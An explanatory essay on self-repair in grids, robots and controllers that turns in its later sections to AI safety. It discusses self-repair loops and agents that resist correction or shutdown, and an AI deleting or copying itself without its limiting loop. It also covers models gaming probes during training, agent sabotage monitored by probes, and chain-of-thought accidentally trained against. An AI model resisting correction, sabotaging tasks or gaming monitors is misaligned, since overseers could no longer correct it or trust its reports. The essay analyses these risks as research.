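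Textures were easier to restore than emojis. After the researchers removed half of a lace-like pattern, the plain 3×3 design recovered 96.38% and the wider one 99.88%. This may be because a texture only needs the right overall look, whereas an emoji needs each feature in its place. In another test, the cells jointly classified a handwritten digit. When the researchers swapped the digit partway through, accuracy recovered by 98% to 99%.

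Some grids failed without any damage. On small colour photographs in ten classes, a 3×3 design trained without the pool was 43.83% accurate within the number of steps used in training. By step 300, its accuracy had fallen to 8.14%, slightly worse than guessing. When trained with the pool, the design was 46.13% accurate at step 300. A larger design did better at first, but its accuracy fell from 72.98% to 54.37%.

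Larger grids are also harder to train, because information from a central seed needs more steps to reach the edges. Training on one picture of 256 by 256 pixels took 14.3 GB of memory, and training on pictures twice as wide needed more than a 24 GB graphics card could hold. Running the grid on a compressed version of the 256-pixel picture cut the memory to under 0.5 GB.

### Regrowth without practice at repair

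The experiments do not show reliable regrowth in grids trained without damage. When Spitznagel and Keuper trained the 3×3 emoji design without the pool, its recovery score was −196% after a hole and −125% after a change of target. In both cases the picture kept getting worse after the disturbance.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on damaged examples, because dropping the pool also removes all training in keeping a finished picture stable. The emoji grids trained for up to about 96 steps, but the researchers cut the hole at about step 150 and scored the result at about step 450. A grid trained without the pool may have drifted away from its picture over those 300 steps even if no hole had been cut.

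Two further runs would separate the causes. The first would leave a grid trained without a pool undamaged until step 450, to measure how far it drifts. The second would train a grid with a pool of finished pictures, none of them with holes. If the second grid stayed stable but could not fill a hole, regrowth would require training on damage. If it did fill the hole, regrowth would be a by-product of learning to keep a picture stable.

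### A robot that tests models of its own body

A grid of cells can regrow missing ones because the surviving cells carry the same rule, but a robot that loses part of a leg has to find another way to walk. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints that works out the shape of its own body.

The robot starts with a random movement and records how its body tilts. A program then generates 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the reading. It searches for the movement on which the models' predictions differ most. The robot performs that movement, and the program revises the models. After 16 such movements, the program uses the most accurate model to design a gait in simulation.

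The robot learns more from each movement if it chooses movements for which its models of its body predict different results. Suppose one model has a short left leg and another a short right leg. If the robot lifts both legs, the two models predict the same tilt, so the movement doesn't help it choose between them. If it stands on both legs, one model predicts a lean to the left and the other to the right, and the tilt sensor's reading rules one of them out.

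When the lower part of a leg broke off, the robot repeated the same process from its best existing model. It detected that the leg had become shorter and produced a new gait that moved it forward. Over 30 repetitions, the robot identified the damage better with chosen movements than with random ones. The researchers measured the effort in physical movements (16) and simulations (about 250,000), not in minutes.

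After the damage, the program could change only the sizes of the limbs in its models, not how they were connected. This restriction made a broken leg easier to diagnose, but none of the models could have correctly described a jammed motor, because a jam does not change a limb's length.

### A robot that searches a map of gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that recovers from damage without diagnosing it. The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers describe each gait. Before the robot went into service, a program simulated millions of gaits and sorted them by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. For each combination of these shares, it kept the fastest gait it found. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each. Designers have to make the map only once per type of robot.

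When the robot's speed drops, it tries the most promising gait on the map and measures the result. The program then revises the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait that leans heavily on the broken leg, and the robot manages only 0.05. The predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg fall too, and the best remaining prediction might be 0.25 for a gait that barely uses it. The search stops at the first gait whose measured speed exceeds 90% of the best prediction left on the map, so it ends if the robot reaches 0.24 with this gait.

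The table compares the median speeds after this search with those of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

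The search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials across the four kinds of damage. With one leg missing, the robot recovered 85% of the speed that the standard gait had lost, but it was still much slower than the speed of 0.32 that the search found for an intact robot. A robotic arm with eight joints adapted to 14 kinds of fault, usually in less than 30 seconds.

The map makes the search fast. When the researchers searched the 36 numbers directly, using a standard version of the same method without the map, they found no working gait. With the map, each failed trial is also evidence against similar gaits, whereas Ashby's machine had to try settings blindly.

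Preparing the map in advance also limits the method. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) argues that the map is specific to one six-legged robot and may not cover every situation. The self-modelling robot instead does most of its computing after the damage. The two experiments used different bodies and faults, so comparing the 16 movements in one with the eight trials in the other doesn't show which method is faster.

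### Damaged robots in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still pursue both self-modelling and direct adjustment of the controller. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) sorts most earlier work into these two approaches and favours self-modelling, which can handle very large changes to the body. Direct adjustment performs very well on a well-defined task but often depends on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation.

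*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) also addresses how a robot can identify its changed body. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) presents a method that requires no prior training, for robots that have lost some or all of the use of their legs. According to the paper, self-diagnosis often requires complex sensors and heavy computation, which a rescue robot may not have time for.

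*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, October 2026) presents a method for choosing a robot's gait without resetting the robot between trials. Each trial starts from the position and speed at which the last one ended, so a gait may do well in a short trial only because of a lucky start. The method uses stored profiles of the gaits, and the uncertainty in their predictions, to choose short trials that should reveal which gait will keep working. The final gait improved in all three classes of damage. Kim scores the final gait separately from the recovery as a whole, because a robot can move poorly during the trials and still end up with a good gait.

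### Controllers that keep working as they fail

Other designs correct errors continuously, without a search. Sawada, Pitti and Quoy (2026), in *CERNet*, taught a humanoid robot to draw the 26 letters by guiding its arm. As the robot draws, a recurrent network predicts the position of the hand, compares the prediction with the actual position, and adjusts its hidden state, but not its weights, to reduce the difference. After an outside force disturbed the arm, the robot returned to the letter. The network was never damaged, so this shows recovery from a push but not from internal damage.

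Urbano, Lanillos and Keemink (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Control with Spikes that Constrain Free Energy*, did damage the network. Their controller, published in March, steers a small group of simulated drones. It keeps an internal estimate of each drone's position, and a neuron fires only if its spike would reduce a quantity called free energy. Apart from terms that stay constant, this is a weighted sum of two squared errors:

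(observed position − estimate)² + (target position − estimate)²

Suppose a drone is at 4, its target is 10, the two errors have equal weight, and each spike raises the estimate by 1. With the estimate at 6, the sum of the squared errors is 4 + 16 = 20. A spike would lower it to 9 + 9 = 18, so the neuron fires. At 7, another spike would raise the sum to 20, so the neuron does not fire. The controller pushes the drone from 4 towards the estimate of 7. As the drone moves, further spikes begin to lower the sum, and the estimate rises towards 10.

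The researchers added four internal failures one after another, without removing the earlier ones:

| Time | Added failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Ten times the noise variance in the neurons' voltages | Slightly more spikes, hardly any change in error |
| 12 seconds | Random changes of up to 10% in connection strengths | Negligible |
| 18 seconds | A quarter of the neurons permanently silenced | Larger error, but the drones still follow their targets |
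| 24 seconds | Signals between neurons take 5 milliseconds instead of 1 | More spikes and moderately larger error, but control remains stable |

The surviving neurons made up for the silenced ones by firing more often. No part of the network has to detect that a neuron has died, because an error that the dead neuron would have corrected keeps growing until a spike from another neuron would reduce it. The survivors could probably fire much more often because neurons in the intact network fire so rarely. In a separate comparison, a version with 100 neurons produced 642 spikes in 30 seconds, or about one per neuron every five seconds.

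This controller counts as an essential loop under the three-question test, because the drones follow their targets only by constantly correcting live errors. The result is limited, though, because the drones are simulated points with simple, linear motion, and the network's weights are fixed, so it can't learn to compensate for a fault. Because the failures accumulated, the result also doesn't show how the delay alone would affect a healthy network.

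### Repairing a controller made of rules

A controller made of explicit rules allows a different kind of repair, because a program can inspect the rules and edit them one at a time. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) describes agents whose plans change as they learn. Before an agent uses a plan, a program proves that the plan satisfies certain constraints. The program checks the plan again each time learning changes it, and repairs it if the change has broken a constraint.

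*Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) applies a similar discipline to a simulated business managing its stock with limited money. Explicit tests diagnose how the controller is failing. Each diagnosis leads to a permitted edit, such as adding a rule, deleting one or changing the rules' order of priority. The edited controller then runs in simulations that were not used to choose the edit.

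The experiments, from July 2026, had three outcomes. When Garrone removed a rule that smooths out orders, the orders became erratic, and a single edit repaired the fault. Other edits partly helped but broke a threshold or a safety limit, so the procedure rejected them. No single edit could repair failures caused by a lack of resources. The successful repair was a favourable case because the fault was the loss of one rule and the permitted edits included adding a rule.

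### Recovery with and without a diagnosis

Most of these systems recover without identifying the fault. The cellular grids and the spiking controller don't need to detect that something has failed. The homeostat and the map-searching robot need a signal that performance has dropped, but not information about the cause. Only the self-modelling robot and the rule-based controller build an explicit description of the fault.

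Recovering without a diagnosis helps when nobody foresaw the fault. Cully and colleagues point out that self-diagnosing robots often fail because the diagnosis is wrong or because their designers supplied no suitable response. The map-searching robot needs only a reliable measure of speed and at least one gait that still works. It would respond to a slippery floor much as it would to a weak leg, which is useful if the only goal is walking.

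Adapting without identifying the cause of a disturbance becomes a problem when the cause goes away. The homeostat, for example, became unstable after the glass fibre was removed. The problem is smaller when the system can quickly search for a new adaptation. After the makeshift repair to its leg, the six-legged robot needed a median of only 29 seconds to find a suitable gait.

A correct diagnosis is useful for more than one task. A robot with an accurate model of its shortened leg can use the same model to plan a turn or a climb, while a revised map of walking speeds contains little information about either. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* makes the related point that methods that only adjust the controller give a robot no way to sense the current shape and position of its body.

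A diagnosis can also give a system a reason to stop searching for a repair. Garrone's procedure can report that no permitted edit will fix a fault. The homeostat, by contrast, keeps switching if none of its settings works. The map-searching robot does stop, because its predictions fall with each failed trial, but the gait it stops at may only be the best of several poor options. An engineer would have to add a minimum acceptable speed for the robot to detect failure.

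Trial and error is also dangerous when a single bad trial can destroy the system. Ashby acknowledged that the homeostat had no defence against an environment with sudden, lethal thresholds, since it changed its behaviour only after a variable had passed its limit. A self-model reduces this risk but does not remove it. Bongard and colleagues' robot can reject bad gaits in simulation, but it still has to make its 16 diagnostic movements with a damaged body.

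## The case for building self-repair into the core, and the objections

An engineer can deal with internal faults by adding a monitor and leaving repairs to people, or by making diagnosis and repair part of the computation that the system needs for its ordinary work. The best argument for building them in has four premises:

1. Faults will occur inside the system while it is in use.
2. A report to someone outside often comes too late to prevent harm.
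3. A control loop inside the system can recognise a departure from proper function.
4. The loop can correct the departure without causing worse harm.

If all four claims are true, a system that reports and repairs its faults is better than one that only reports them, and diagnosis belongs in the core.

### Homeostatic agents and goals that grow back

Some proponents start from interoception, the body's sensing of its own internal condition. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, distinguishes internal variables that steer an agent's behaviour from "passive telemetry", which doesn't. Each steering variable, such as energy or heat, has a preferred range, and leaving that range costs the agent reward:

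reward = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the preferred ranges

Suppose a robot's motor should stay below 60 degrees, each degree above that adds 1 to a penalty, and the penalty is multiplied by a weight λ of 2 and subtracted from the task's reward. A job worth 10 then brings a net reward of 4 if it heats the motor to 63 degrees, and −2 if it heats it to 66. Candia-Rivera hopes that such a penalty will stop success at a task from making up for internal breakdown. Subtraction alone can't guarantee this, because a job worth 100 that heats the motor to 66 degrees would still bring 88. The full design therefore adds hard limits that take priority over exploration. It is a proposal, and Candia-Rivera lists the experiments that would test it.

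*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should be vulnerable, so that damage makes it harder for them to keep operating. Such an agent has to model the state of its own sensors and motors, because a plan that relies on a broken arm won't work. If it predicts its own decline and can't prevent it, the resulting "stress" signals that its model of the world or its way of acting needs to change.

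Proponents cite simulations of paired agents, each of which had to keep its own internal state in balance. Agents that could only observe their partner's state didn't help the partner, but agents did help when the partner's imbalance also counted as their own. The simulations tested care for another agent rather than self-repair, and the result is unsurprising in agents that learn from reward. Still, it shows that information about a problem may change nothing until something connects it to action.

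In *Goals That Grow Back*, Ben Goertzel, who is developing an AI system called Hyperon, applies the idea of self-repair to goals. He asks what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states an AI system's goal, such as a line in its prompt. He argues that in most current systems, nothing would bring the goal back. But a person who lost the goal of being honest would still notice deceptions and remember the harm lies had done, so the goal would probably form again. On this view, a system has a goal only if its ordinary processes would rebuild the goal and its control over behaviour after a loss.

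Goertzel imagines a score that is zero when a goal fully controls the system and rises as the memories and connections supporting that goal disappear. The system possesses the goal if its ordinary thinking brings the score back down and a little damage raises it only a little. An experimenter could copy the system, delete parts of the copy and plot recovery time against damage. Goertzel (2024) had proposed a rule for deliberate changes in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, and this idea extends it to accidental ones. Goertzel has published the theory but no measurements of recovery yet.

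### Faults and late reports

Flipped bits and worn memristors already support the premise that faults will occur. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case in which reports also came late. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error more common, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Two other bugs appeared in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the error began.

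All three faults were in the software that runs the network, not in its weights. A repair loop in the network's core could not have sent a request to a different server, and could have detected a wrongly chosen character only after it was in the text. Anthropic's remedy was to test quality continuously on the systems customers use, so that faults are reported sooner, though still from outside the core.

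The risk that repair will come too late is therefore a reason to make it automatic, but not necessarily to build it into the core. For example, Ranger's range limits act before the network's next operation, but the network can work without them.

A better reason to build self-repair into the core is that an added repair loop can break without anyone noticing, because the system keeps doing its ordinary work. A self-balancing scooter depends on its balancing loop, so the rider notices immediately if the loop fails. But the rider also falls off, whereas a network whose range limits fail only loses some protection. If a system depends on its repair loop, a failure in that loop can stop the whole system.

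### The set-point problem

Suppose two copies of a network each contain the same weight of 2. In one copy, a bit flips in memory and the weight becomes −2. In the other, a developer changes the weight to −2 because tests showed that the old value made the network give dangerous advice. The copies are now identical, so they produce the same activations on every input.

Any loop that reads only the network's current state and compares it with a stored set point must act the same way in both copies. Restoring the weight to 2 repairs the fault in one copy but undoes the safety correction in the other, while leaving it at −2 keeps both the fault and the correction. The two changes differ in their origin and purpose, which the weight does not record.

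The developer could solve this by changing the set point along with the weight, or by attaching a signature that the loop can check. Both methods rely on information from outside the network, so the loop alone no longer determines what counts as proper function.

Permission also doesn't guarantee that a change is good, so a loop that accepts every authorised change can accept harmful ones. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its coding tool in spring 2026 to three of the company's own changes. According to the description quoted in Willison (2026), one change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made the tool clear it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful.

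A self-repair loop can block corrections that developers intend. This problem is small when the loop prevents only changes they never want, such as flipped bits, and an engineer can recalculate a checksum after every update. It is much larger for goals, refusals and personality, because developers' corrections are often meant to change exactly what the loop would measure.

A reader commented on Goertzel's essay that the dial detects when a system has moved away from its goal but doesn't distinguish damage from justified revision. The system could therefore treat the correction of a deeply held value as damage and restore the old goal. Goertzel does propose a gate that checks deliberate changes before they happen, but it compares the size of the disruption with the system's capacity for repair and doesn't assess whether the new goal is better. Self-repair could therefore keep restoring a dangerous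 goal as well as a valuable one.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share human priorities. They offer no experimental evidence for this. The steering resistance that McKenzie and colleagues found raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it could also work against helpful interventions.

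*Hierarchical goal induction with ethics* proposes keeping goals outside any loop that persists. One component writes the goal on a shared notepad, and another reads it and acts, with no lasting process that could oppose a change. Such a goal would fail Goertzel's test, however, because nothing would restore it if a fault erased the notepad.

Even with the right set point, the sensor may not measure what its designers think. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, as detectors of true answers. If a probe's training examples come only from prompts that call for the true answer, its designers can't tell from that data whether it has learned to recognise the truth or whichever answer the prompt calls for. Two probes that were perfect on new examples of this kind had ROC-AUC scores of 0.986 and 0.080 on the same trials under a different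 prompt. The second probe nearly always ranked the two kinds of answer the wrong way round, so a repair loop that relied on it would push the model away from the truth.

### Byrnes on the brain and set points

Arguments for homeostatic AI draw much of their appeal from biology. *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series by the blog SlimeMoldTimeMold, presents control loops as a general theory of psychology. Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, responded that such loops are real and important, but that set-point control explains much less of the brain than some of its supporters believe.

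Even hunger doesn't fit the thermostat diagram neatly. A hormone from an empty stomach makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus more active, and signals from a full gut and from fat cells make them less active. These neurons affect appetite, pain tolerance and how much energy the body uses to produce heat. Byrnes calls this feedback control, but finds no clear set point, comparator or error signal in it.

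Other behaviour is even harder to explain as error correction. Someone may skip a drink to avoid needing the toilet later, although the bladder's error signal is currently zero. Angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, which would increase an error rather than reduce it. A joke gives pleasure, but describing that pleasure as the correction of a lack of laughter doesn't explain it.

These objections weaken the inference that AI needs set points because brains use them, but they don't show that an engineered repair loop would fail. They also make the problem of authorised updates harder in one respect. If a network learned feedback like the hunger neurons', with its balance point spread over many connections, a developer would have no single number to edit to change its target.

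Byrnes also rejects the idea that AI built from control loops would be safe because it would stop once its errors were small. Humans have such loops, and Byrnes gives the example of a mob boss who threatens to kill a man's children in ten years. The father would gather money and allies, protect his own life, and avoid anything that might make him care less about his children. An AI with a loop that limits its effort might also delete the loop from its code, or make a copy of itself without it. This would be harder if the AI needed the loop to function normally, but that would not ensure that the loop has a safe target.

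### Damage that compensation hides

A successful repair can also cause harm by removing the warning that something is wrong. Suppose a system needs an output of 12, which its main unit normally supplies. Three backups can each supply up to 4, and a loop activates them when the output starts to fall. The main unit loses 3 each month until it supplies nothing, but the backups keep the total at 12. When one backup then fails, the output drops to 8, with no earlier drop to show that the main unit was failing.

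| Month | Main unit | Backups | Output | Unused reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Anyone who watches only the output sees four months of normal performance and then a sudden drop. They wrongly blame the failed backup, when the main unit had been failing all along and losing the backup in month 0 would have had no effect.

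Hidden failures greatly reduce the value of backups. Suppose a system has a main unit and three backups, each of which can do the whole job alone and has a 10% chance of failing in any month. If an engineer replaces failed units every month, the chance that all four fail in the same month is about 0.1% over ten months. If nobody notices the failures, the chance that all four have failed by the end of the ten months is about 18%, which is still better than the 65% chance of failure for a single unit with no backup.

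Anthropic's bugs from 2025 include two cases of hidden damage. The company's tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A workaround also hid one of the bugs for months. Engineers added it in December 2024 after finding that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

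Repair can also fall behind gradually. Suppose each round of changes and damage raises the reading on Goertzel's dial by 10. If repair halves the reading between rounds, the peaks are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, and never pass 20. If repair can remove only 4 each time, the peaks rise by 6 per round and reach 64 by the tenth, although no single round looks alarming. An attacker could cause this without changing the goal, by taking away the computing resources that repair needs. Goertzel would therefore guarantee repair a minimum share of those resources.

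### When the sensor fails with the system

A loop in the core has to build its sensor from the network it checks. Suppose a loop tracks the ratio between two activations, which should be 3 to 1. If a fault halves both, from 6 and 2 to 3 and 1, the ratio stays the same and the loop does nothing. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes a related weakness in agents that maintain themselves, defining vulnerability as a circle in which a worsening internal state makes the agent less able to correct that state.

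Sensors can also drift while the network is learning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a probe that gave a positive score when a model had enough information to derive an answer. The probe was 99% accurate on one of the original models. The researchers then applied it to versions of this model that had learned to bluff during further training. In ten such runs, questions without a derivable answer had average scores between +2 and +13, while the others averaged between +22 and +27. The probe could still largely separate the two groups, but zero was no longer the right cutoff, and the average unanswerable question was classified as answerable. A higher cutoff could correct much of this, but choosing it requires new examples with known answers.

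A bad reading does more harm when the system acts on it. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) proposes an agent that measures its "stress" as the distance from a set point and learns faster when stress is high. This is sensible if the agent's behaviour is causing the stress, but if the cause is a broken sensor, faster learning could overwrite behaviour that was working well.

Training on a diagnostic signal creates a different problem, because the network can learn to change the reading without changing what it is supposed to measure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on language models that complied with harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B from which researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. A probe scored the model's activations for harmfulness, and training pushed the score down. When the probe stayed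 fixed during training, the activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model kept giving harmful answers.

When the researchers refitted the probe after every update to the model, harmful answers became much less common. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, the model interpreted "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A new probe detected harmfulness about as well in the trained model as in the original. Training on a diagnostic signal therefore doesn't have to destroy the information the probe detects, provided that the probe is refitted as the network changes. Each refit used the same 1,500 labelled examples, so the probe still depended on an outside standard.

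The separation between diagnosis and training can also fail by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed in 2026 that training had rewarded or penalised the reasoning in several released models. The company found no clear loss of useful information but expects one if the reasoning is rewarded or penalised strongly enough. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's review of the disclosure that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the reward function and went unnoticed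 for a long time.

### Limits, reference values and a log of effort

One reply to the set-point problem is to let people set the reference values and prevent the loop from changing them. In the example of the two identical networks, the developer would edit the weight and its reference value together, and the loop would then preserve the correction. People must then specify proper function, even for cases they never considered. Activation capping, with its minimum calibrated on English, is an example of how this can go wrong. An attacker who can change the reference values can also make the loop preserve damage.

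Engineers can also limit how much a loop may correct. Candia-Rivera recommends that adaptive systems keep their adjustments within preset bounds. In the three-backup example, suppose the loop may draw no more than 6 from the backups without a person's approval. The output then falls to 9 in month 3, which reveals the fault while half of the reserve is still unused. The drawback is a visible loss of performance that the system could have avoided. Limiting each correction's size also doesn't stop small corrections from adding up to a large unwanted change, and a tight limit may keep the loop from handling a sudden, severe fault.

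A third safeguard is to record how much the loop is compensating, as a voltage clamp does by measuring the current needed to hold the voltage steady. In the three-backup example, the backups' contribution rises from 0 to 3 in the first month, four months before the output drops. A controller that rolls back bad updates could similarly count its rollbacks.

However, effort is an ambiguous signal because it also rises when the job gets harder, as when a robot walks uphill. An engineer therefore has to compare it with the effort a healthy system would need for the same job. If the sensor is stuck at a normal reading, the loop makes no effort and the log shows no problem. Passive compensation has no separate correction to record, although an experimenter who knows which units act as backups can track their activity. A log also helps only if someone reads it or a device responds to it in time.

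### A monitor beside the loop

An independent monitor can check the loop's work and catch some faults that a shared sensor would miss. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared several ways of detecting when an AI agent was sabotaging its task, with each detector set to raise false alarms 1% of the time. The best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than the agent's own monitoring, its self-report, or a separate language model acting as a monitor. For the largest Qwen3.5 agent, the probe outperformed the separate model by 25 to 28 percentage points.

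Outside judgement did better than self-report in this comparison, but the two outside methods involve a trade-off. A probe's designers control how it interprets the activations, but the activations come from the network being checked, so the probe can drift or fail along with it. The separate model avoided that weakness but caught less than the probe. Because sabotage differs from accidental damage, the ranking might change for ordinary faults.

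In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines a monitor with a repair loop to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. During training, further probes score these repairs, and the model learns from the scores.

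The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the repair, so the model being trained can't raise its score just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, so Prasad and colleagues also rewarded clear, relevant text. They think the safeguard worked in their experiment but might fail with more training.

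With the complete system, the model made 58% fewer false claims. Of those 58 points, 10 came from changes in the model's ordinary answers and 13 from repairs to individual claims. The other 35 came from putting the repairs into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the later text more accurate because the model was continuing from corrected text.

The monitor still limited the system, catching only 56% of the trained model's false claims. The model then mishandled 42% of the claims the monitor caught, so the system properly dealt with only about a third of all the false claims. A frozen copy also can't learn new facts, so it may penalise a correct repair if the trained model later acquires better information. Updating the copy would fix that, but someone would first have to check that the newer model was healthy.
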